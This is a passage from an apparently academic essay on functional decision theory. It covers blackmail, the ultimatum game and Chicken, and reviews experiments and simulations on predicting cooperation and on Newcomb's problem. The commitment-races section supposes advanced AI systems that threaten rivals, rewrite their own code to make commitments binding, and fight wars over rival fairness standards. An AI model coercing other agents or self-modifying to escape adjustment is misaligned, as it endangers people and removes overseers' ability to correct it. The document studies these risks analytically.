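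She doesn't need FDT for this protection, because any visible chance of refusal deters him. Schwarz suggests that pride or a vengeful streak would be enough. If someone would rather expose the blackmailer and be ruined than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and blackmailers who know this about her will choose somebody else. But her pride has to be very strong. In the $1 case, she must mind submitting as much as losing $999,999. A proud person also refuses when the blackmailer threatens everybody, whereas someone following FDT would pay if she knew he did this.

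### The ultimatum game

People can also lose by accepting bad offers too readily. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose they play once, anonymously, for $10 in whole dollars. A responder who follows CDT and cares only about money accepts $1, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers her $1 and keeps $9.

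Suppose her policy is to reject anything below $4. The proposer foresees this with probability q and offers $4. Otherwise he offers $1, which she rejects. Her policy earns 4q dollars on average, compared with $1 for accepting everything, so it is better if q is above 25%. This threshold is far below the accuracy needed for refusing to pay a blackmailer, because she risks only $1 to gain $3.

When the responder rejects the $1, she gives up money in a situation that her policy would usually have prevented, just as the company does when it refuses to pay for its data. The defender of pragmatic FDT uses this game to argue that such losses are familiar from game theory. The proposer has to predict how she would respond to a low offer before he decides whether to make one. However, a responder who follows CDT can also reject the $1 if she rejects low offers because they insult her.

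She can make her policy less costly by rejecting bad offers only some of the time. Suppose she thinks $5 is fair and accepts an offer of $1 with probability 55%. A proposer who offers $1 then expects to keep 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than the $5 he would keep by offering $5. If he misjudges her and offers $1 anyway, she still gets it more than half the time. This policy is better than accepting everything if q is above about 10%, whereas always rejecting offers below $5 is better only if q is above 20%.

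These calculations give her no reason to stop at a fair share. If there is a 50% chance that the proposer foresees her policy, and he gives in whenever he foresees it, insisting on $5 is worth $2.50 and insisting on $9 is worth $4.50. A proposer who follows CDT gives in because he would rather have $1 than nothing. But a proposer who also chooses policies may already have decided never to offer more than $1, in which case neither gets anything.

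### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this can lead to disaster. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Each therefore gains by committing before learning what the other has committed to.

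The classic example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve or die. If both throw out their wheels before noticing what the other has done, they crash. The outcome depends on what each driver knows when she commits, not on who acts first in time. If a driver has not yet committed when she works out that her opponent will never swerve, she loses.

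Agents in the race gain by committing before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once. An ideal agent could consider everything first, but a bounded agent has to decide how long to think before she commits. The longer she takes, the more likely she is to find out what someone else demands. Kokotajlo says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

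Agents can end up fighting even if each means only to resist bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use slightly different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose they must divide 100 acres, and the second system can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50 acres, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first system insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and the second on the Nash split, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lead to war.

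One objection is that people rarely fight such wars, so machines probably won't either. Kokotajlo replies that a machine could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and that some machines might be too powerful for others to punish. He adds that people do make brutal threats and get into costly fights, especially where there is no government. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

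### Whether following FDT prevents the conflict

DiGiovanni agrees that updatelessness could prevent foolish commitments, but he argues that it doesn't prevent the conflict itself. Instead of racing to commit, an updateless agent can decide later what a wiser version of her past self would have committed to. This could keep her from being bound by, for example, a commitment she would have made only because she overlooked a fair compromise. But if both agents ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

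Suppose a driver gets 1 if she keeps going and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other doesn't, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If she expects the other to swerve with probability s, keeping going is worth s − 10(1 − s) and swerving is worth −(1 − s). She keeps going if s is above 90%. Two updateless drivers who are each 95% sure that the other will swerve therefore crash. Both may have reasoned correctly from what they believed beforehand, since they need not have started with the same beliefs.

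If the two drivers computed the same function, FDT would prevent the crash, because each would compare both swerving with both keeping going. Even a weak link would help. Let q now be the chance that the other driver's choice mirrors hers, and suppose she is certain that he will otherwise swerve. Keeping going is worth (1 − q) − 10q and swerving is worth 0, so she swerves if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. An approximator who doubts that her opponent is even that similar to her may still crash.

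DiGiovanni gives several reasons for doubt. Like Kollin's twins, two agents who accept the same theory as an ideal may apply it differently. They may also have learned to bargain against different kinds of opponents. Refusing to compromise might work well for an agent that has mostly met opponents who give in, and badly for one that hasn't. So there may be no single best way of bargaining that all capable agents would converge on. The players in Chicken and the ultimatum game also disagree about which outcome to aim for, a difficulty the twins don't face.

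A common reply is that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni answers that this solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to the agent's. The agent has no strong reason to expect such a response, because it is refusing to adjust its own policy to the other side's, and the other side may refuse for the same reason.

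He also discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents who disagree about what is fair. Each agent starts from the outcome she considers fair and then makes a series of offers, each worse for her than the last and slightly worse for the other side. If her fair outcome gives both sides 100, her next offer might give her 98 and the other side 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. When the two series meet, the agents have lost something but avoided a fight. Neither can gain by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, because the other's concessions never make her better off.

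DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works if both sides agree to it, but doubts that both always would. A ruthless agent might be confident that a friendly one will back down, and might not mind a fight very much. It may then stay out of the procedure, because the friendly agent can safely demand more once she knows that a fight is unlikely. She could promise not to demand more, but she would have to prove how she would have behaved if the ruthless agent had stayed out, which is hard to do. DiGiovanni still thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and claims only that following FDT, or any similar theory, doesn't guarantee that they will.

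The debate remains unresolved. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could easily resist pressure from another agent by committing before simulating that agent. Within days, its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. In the dispute over 100 acres, the two demands total about 117, so the systems would need some way to give up about 17 acres between them after each had committed to giving up none.

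## What experiments show about real reasoners

FDT recommends paying a driver whose predictions are right slightly more than half the time, but it recommends refusing a small blackmail demand only if the blackmailer's predictions are almost never wrong. How often its followers would face its harsher advice therefore depends on how well people predict one another. It also depends on whether people already choose as if their choices were linked to other people's, because an agent approximating FDT starts from her existing habits. Psychologists and economists have studied both questions, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma.

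### Forecasts after a conversation

The economist Robert Frank described emotions as commitment devices. With Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), he tested whether people can tell who will cooperate. They put 99 students into groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two, and predicted their choices. A student earned $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

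In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this experiment with two replications by other researchers and three of their own. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a guesser predicting cooperation are twice as high for a partner who cooperates as for one who defects, and a ratio of 1 means the guesses are no better than chance. If a guesser recognises cooperators and defectors equally well, with probability a, the odds ratio is (a/(1 − a))². This formula gives the last column of the table, which allows comparison with a predictor's accuracy.

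| Study | Participants | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) | 62% |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) | 49% |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) | 60% |
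| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) | 67% |
| All six studies together | 702 | 1,368 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) | 60% |

The last row includes Frank's experiment and one by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012), in which 158 people made one prediction each. The row's interval corresponds to an accuracy of 54% to 65%. The studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. The study that found no effect had the largest groups, which may have given people less opportunity to judge each other. Sparks and colleagues left out players who had promised to defect. Those players' partners always predicted correctly, so including them would have raised the estimate.

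A guesser who beats chance can still do worse than someone who always predicts the more common choice. *How much is convenient to defect?* (2014) cites a game show in which 54.5% of players cooperated after talking for about 30 seconds. Always predicting cooperation would have been right 54.5% of the time, so a guesser with 60% accuracy would do a little better. But if 70% of players cooperated, he would do worse than someone who always predicted cooperation. Even a player he judged to be a defector would have a 61% chance of cooperating. In the first study by Sparks and colleagues, players who already knew each other were right 70% of the time, when chance alone would have given 74.5%.

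FDT's recommendations depend less on the base rate than on how much the forecast varies with the person. At 60% accuracy, a predictor is 20 percentage points more likely to classify a cooperator as a cooperator than to classify a defector as one. That difference is enough to make taking one box the better choice in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver the better policy. It is far too small to produce FDT's extreme recommendation in Bomb, which requires an almost infallible predictor. If a blackmailer with 60% accuracy threatens a $1,000,000 loss, FDT recommends paying any demand below about $667,000.

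The leg case is less reassuring, because 60% accuracy would be enough for FDT to recommend cutting off the leg if losing it is a tenth as bad as never waking. The policy of cutting it off would then be worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the value of waking, and the policy of keeping it would be worth 40%. However, the students were forecasting a choice about a few dollars that their partners would make within minutes. Forecasts of a choice about a leg thirty years ahead would probably be less accurate.

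All these calculations also assume that the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. The experiments compared different people and didn't change one person's decision to see whether the forecast changed too. A guesser who had noticed that fidgety people tend to defect could predict well even if deciding to cooperate didn't stop the fidgeting. Sparks and colleagues found tentative signs that guessers rely more on cues that someone intends to defect than on signals of cooperation. If the intention produces those cues, someone who sincerely decides to cooperate before the conversation will look more trustworthy. That effect is causal, so a follower of CDT would also gain by deciding early to cooperate.

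The results weigh against Gauthier's argument that constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones, at least with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each player judges the other independently with 60% accuracy, two constrained maximisers recognise each other 36% of the time, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 40% of the time. Gauthier's argument works only if mutual recognition is more than twice as common as being fooled, however many constrained maximisers there are. Even the 67% accuracy in the most successful study is too low to meet this condition.

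### Cooperation before and after the other's move is known

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky examined whether people choose differently when they don't know what the other player has done. Their subjects played a series of prisoner's dilemmas without learning the results. Sometimes they knew that the other player had defected, sometimes they knew that he had cooperated, and sometimes they knew neither. According to *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014), the rates of cooperation were

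- 3% when they knew that the other player had defected;
- 16% when they knew that he had cooperated;
- 37% when they didn't know.

Players cooperated more often when they didn't know whether the other player had cooperated or defected than when they did know. This is odd because a player who would defect in either case has no apparent reason to cooperate just because she doesn't know which case she is in. If people had considered the two possibilities and chosen as they did when they knew the answer, between 3% and 16% of them would have cooperated. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", in which they act as if their choice could influence the other player's, although they know that it can't.

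Someone who reasons this way until she learns the facts, and then treats them as settled, would behave much like a follower of EDT. She would avoid the extreme advice that comes from updatelessness, but would also refuse to pay the driver once she was safe.

But the experiment doesn't show that people can't be updateless, because a perfect follower of FDT might also defect after learning the other player's move. The other player chose without knowing her move, so his choice can mirror what she does when she doesn't know his, but it needn't depend on how she would respond to learning that he cooperated. In the transparent boxes, by contrast, the predictor forecasts exactly how she would respond to seeing both boxes full. A closer test would need a first player who cooperates only if he expects the second player to cooperate after seeing his move.

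The size of the drop also varies between games. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports an experiment in which people moved one after another and said what they would do after each possible history. They cooperated about equally often whether they had seen full cooperation, partial cooperation or none. Of the first movers, 52.9% cooperated. After seeing only defection, 43.5% of second movers still cooperated, as did 41.2% of those who didn't know their place in the order. This wasn't a replication of Shafir and Tversky's experiment, and early players had a causal reason to cooperate, since later players might respond to their choices.

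Several explanations of Shafir and Tversky's result don't require people to think they can influence anyone. One is social projection, in which people take their own inclinations as evidence about what others will do. A player who finds herself about to cooperate may conclude that people like her usually cooperate, and that her partner probably will too. Once she sees his move, she can learn nothing more about it from her own inclination. This reasoning resembles EDT only if she would also think him less likely to cooperate if she changed her mind. If she expects him to cooperate whatever she does, she still gains by defecting.

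People may also choose differently when they think their partner will probably cooperate than when they are told that he has. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) argues that earlier analyses confused the other player's actual move with the subject's expectation of it. If the two are kept separate, the 37% could be consistent with ordinary probability theory, without anything quasi-magical. But the distinction alone doesn't explain why uncertainty makes people more generous.

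Concern for other people explains part of the pattern. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider motives such as dislike of inequality and a wish to increase the total payoff. Someone who dislikes taking advantage of a cooperator will cooperate more often when she knows she is facing one, which fits the rise from 3% to 16%. If this were her only motive, she should cooperate most when she is sure of her partner's cooperation, but people cooperated more than twice as often when they weren't sure. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Supplement to "Magical thinking"*, show formally that their model of magical thinking in such games is distinct from well-known models of altruism, inequality aversion and reciprocity.

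Some of the cooperation in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may come from confusion. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that cooperated until they defected and then defected for good. The players knew its strategy and had no reason to be kind to it, yet only 1–3% always chose as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. If people make so many mistakes in this simple setting, it is risky to treat every cooperative move in Shafir and Tversky's experiment as a sign of how someone thinks about linked choices.

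### Players who think they are easy to read

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed a model of "translucent players", people who cooperate because they think others may notice a change of plan. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. She intends to cooperate and thinks that he will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switches to defection, he will notice with probability α and defect too. Then

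- keeping to her plan is worth βb − c;
- switching to defection is worth (1 − α)βb.

A player who plans to cooperate should keep to her plan if αβb ≥ c, where α is the probability she gives to the other player noticing a change of plan, β is the probability she gives to him cooperating, b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. If she thinks he is 80% likely to cooperate and 25% likely to notice a change of plan, αβ is 0.2, so she cooperates when the benefit is at least five times the cost. If α is zero, she always defects, as in standard game theory.

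The product αβ plays the same role as q, the probability that the other player mirrors the agent's choice. With these payoffs, an FDT agent cooperates when qb exceeds c. But a translucent player reasons causally. She thinks the other player would detect her change of plan and defect in response, so CDT recommends cooperating, given her beliefs.

Those beliefs needn't be accurate. If a player's partner did whatever he expected her to do, and his forecasts were 60% accurate, switching from cooperation to defection would lower the chance that he cooperated from 60% to 40%. That again makes αβ equal to 0.2, so cooperation would be worthwhile only if the benefit were at least five times the cost. In Frank's experiment the benefit was only twice the cost, so students who cooperated because they feared detection would have been overestimating how easy they were to read.

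In many experiments, players are anonymous and communicate only through computers, so nobody could notice a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs no longer apply. They point to studies in which pictures of watching eyes led people to give more money and drop less litter. They add that in everyday life, people who will meet again can take the future into account by assuming some translucency.

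The model fits several known patterns. People cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller, as the condition implies. In a public goods game, each of N players can pay a dollar into a pool, which returns ρ dollars to every player for each dollar paid in. A translucent player contributes if αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. With αβ at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, she contributes only in groups of six or more, and people do contribute more in larger groups. The model also correctly predicts that firms competing on price cooperate less as their number grows, because each extra firm might undercut the rest.

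Some rival models predict cooperation less well than translucency does. In quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Defection always pays more in a single prisoner's dilemma, so this model implies that fewer than half of players will cooperate. Yet close to 80% cooperated in an experiment where the benefit of cooperation was ten times the cost. But a model by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns as translucency.

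Capraro and Halpern use a game to distinguish the two. One person must either take a sum of money from another or give up the same sum. Charness and Rabin's model implies that she will take the money, but 25% of people gave up money instead. Translucency can explain this if people imagine that their friends might find out and approve, though this adds an audience to the original model.

All this evidence concerns whether cooperation rises or falls, and the model doesn't predict how many people will cooperate. Capraro and Halpern derive the patterns by assuming that people with every combination of α and β exist. They acknowledge that experimenters still need to find out whether people believe they are translucent, and how large α is.

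The model also explains most of the drop in cooperation that Shafir and Tversky found. A player who knows what the other player has done defects because the other player can no longer react to a change in her plan. The model doesn't explain why 16% cooperated anyway. A translucent player would also take both transparent boxes and pay $100 to avoid the bomb, because by then nobody is left to detect her intentions. If most apparent followers of FDT are like this, they will avoid its extreme recommendations without having to resist them.

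### What people say about Newcomb's problem

Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program had made the prediction from a database of earlier choices. Most of them took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* compares this result with two older ones and adds two new experiments. The table lists all five results.

| Respondents | Number | One box | Two boxes |
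|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| First new experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Second new experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |

In both new experiments, people had to imagine that they could take or refuse $1,000, and that a very reliable predictor had already paid $1 million into their bank account if it expected them to refuse. Refusing corresponds to taking one box. The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. Its participants were recruited through a different website, were told that the predictor had collected its information before the show, and had to say what they would receive in all four combinations of choice and prediction. Participants in the first experiment had to say this only for the two combinations in which the predictor was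 right.

According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, the extra questions probably made the larger difference. Shafir and Tversky had also tried to rule out the possibility that a choice could affect an earlier prediction, and a majority of their subjects still took one box. The questions drew attention to what happens when the predictor is wrong, and so to the fact that the money is either already there or not. This is plausible, but three things changed at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. The experimenters also excluded about 71% of the people they recruited each time, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so those who remained may be unusual.

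Participants in the second experiment also said what they would prefer to discover if they woke up and couldn't remember their choice. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes should still hope to learn that she took one, because that would mean she was almost certainly rich. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken both. They gave CDT's answer without drawing the distinction that causal decision theorists use to defend it. People who take one box may likewise reach FDT's answer for reasons unrelated to FDT.

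Philosophers are more evenly divided. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers (2020), about 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and about 40% towards taking two. The others were undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or held some other view. The survey asked about the original problem, in which EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box, so the 31% aren't necessarily sympathetic to FDT and may well reject its advice about transparent boxes or Bomb.

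None of these studies tested people trained in FDT. The nearest evidence is a survey of readers of LessWrong, the site where people developed many of the ideas behind the theory. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that only 6.6% of about 1,180 respondents chose two boxes. Another 32% were unsure, didn't understand the question or gave no answer, which leaves about 61% for one box. In a separate poll, 77% of respondents said they were at least 80% confident that taking one box was right.

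Even these readers may not have been applying FDT, since the post suggests that some of them allowed for uncertainty about which decision theory was correct. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that one-boxing is right, and that if it is, one-boxing is worth $999,000 more. She expects to gain $9,990 from that chance and to lose $990 from the 99% chance that two-boxing is right, so she takes one box although she is almost sure that CDT is correct. A better test would ask people who accept FDT to make real choices after seeing an outcome, such as whether to repay a stranger who helped them because he expected them to pay.

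### FDT agents under selection

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations in which agents programmed to follow FDT compete against CDT agents and some simpler types. Agents that earn more leave more copies of themselves. Topper left out EDT agents because he considered the theory unpopular and flawed.

In his prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 7 if both cooperate, 4 if both defect and 1 for cooperating with a defector. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents that always cooperate. Before each game, each agent receives a signal that identifies her opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and otherwise defect, while CDT agents always defect. In the first generation, FDT agents earn 6.8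 on average, CDT agents 6.1 and agents that always cooperate 3.1. Over 750 generations, the FDT agents take over the population.

FDT agents need a fairly accurate signal to outperform CDT agents. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, they always defect and do no better. They start to do better at about 65%. With three types of agent, 65% accuracy means that an FDT agent is about 3.7 times as likely as a CDT agent to produce the FDT signal. People who guess with 60% accuracy judge cooperators cooperative only 1.5 times as often as they judge defectors cooperative. They would therefore do better to defect in Topper's game, though a weaker signal could be enough with other payoffs.

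FDT agents can also take over a population that is almost entirely CDT agents, but only because random mutations keep adding FDT agents. Once FDT agents are common enough to meet often, they cooperate with each other. When Topper turned mutation off, CDT agents kept their majority of about nine to one.

A second simulation uses the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. FDT agents earn 9,910 on average and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spreads very quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. The lowest predictor accuracy among those three was about 69%.

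In the third game, everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. FDT agents take into account that other FDT agents will make the same guess as they do. CDT agents ignore other CDT agents, which Topper admits is a rather shallow way to model them. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result depends heavily on that assumption, since an agent can follow CDT and still estimate what other CDT agents will guess.

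The other results also depend on Topper's assumptions. Two FDT agents that receive the same signal always make the same choice, so Kollin's problem of slightly different approximations can't arise. Elsewhere, Topper assumes that a partial match counts too, and treats two players whose decisions are 80% correlated as if setting one decision also set the other with probability 0.8. That would be enough for cooperation with the payoffs above, where the threshold is 75%, but Kollin disputes that a partial match counts. The CDT agents also can't build a reputation, sign a contract or rewrite themselves, which are their usual ways of securing cooperation.

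Selection also rewards agents for their average result over many situations. Topper hoped this would settle the argument about acts that bring no benefit at the time, but critics of FDT already accept that such policies can do better on average. A simulation of Bomb would favour agents that take Left, but we would learn nothing new from it about what an agent should do on finding a bomb.

Two copies of a language model are closer to Topper's agents than two people are, because they run the same program. But a model's answer to Newcomb's problem is weak evidence of how it would act, since it may be repeating arguments from its training text. In a better test, the experimenter would tell the model in some rounds that it was playing against a copy of itself, and in others that its opponent was a different model or a program with a fixed move. If the model cooperated only with the copy, the experimenter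 could reveal the copy's move before the model chose, as Shafir and Tversky did with people. This would test for updatelessness only if the copy based its move on a forecast of how the model would respond to seeing it.
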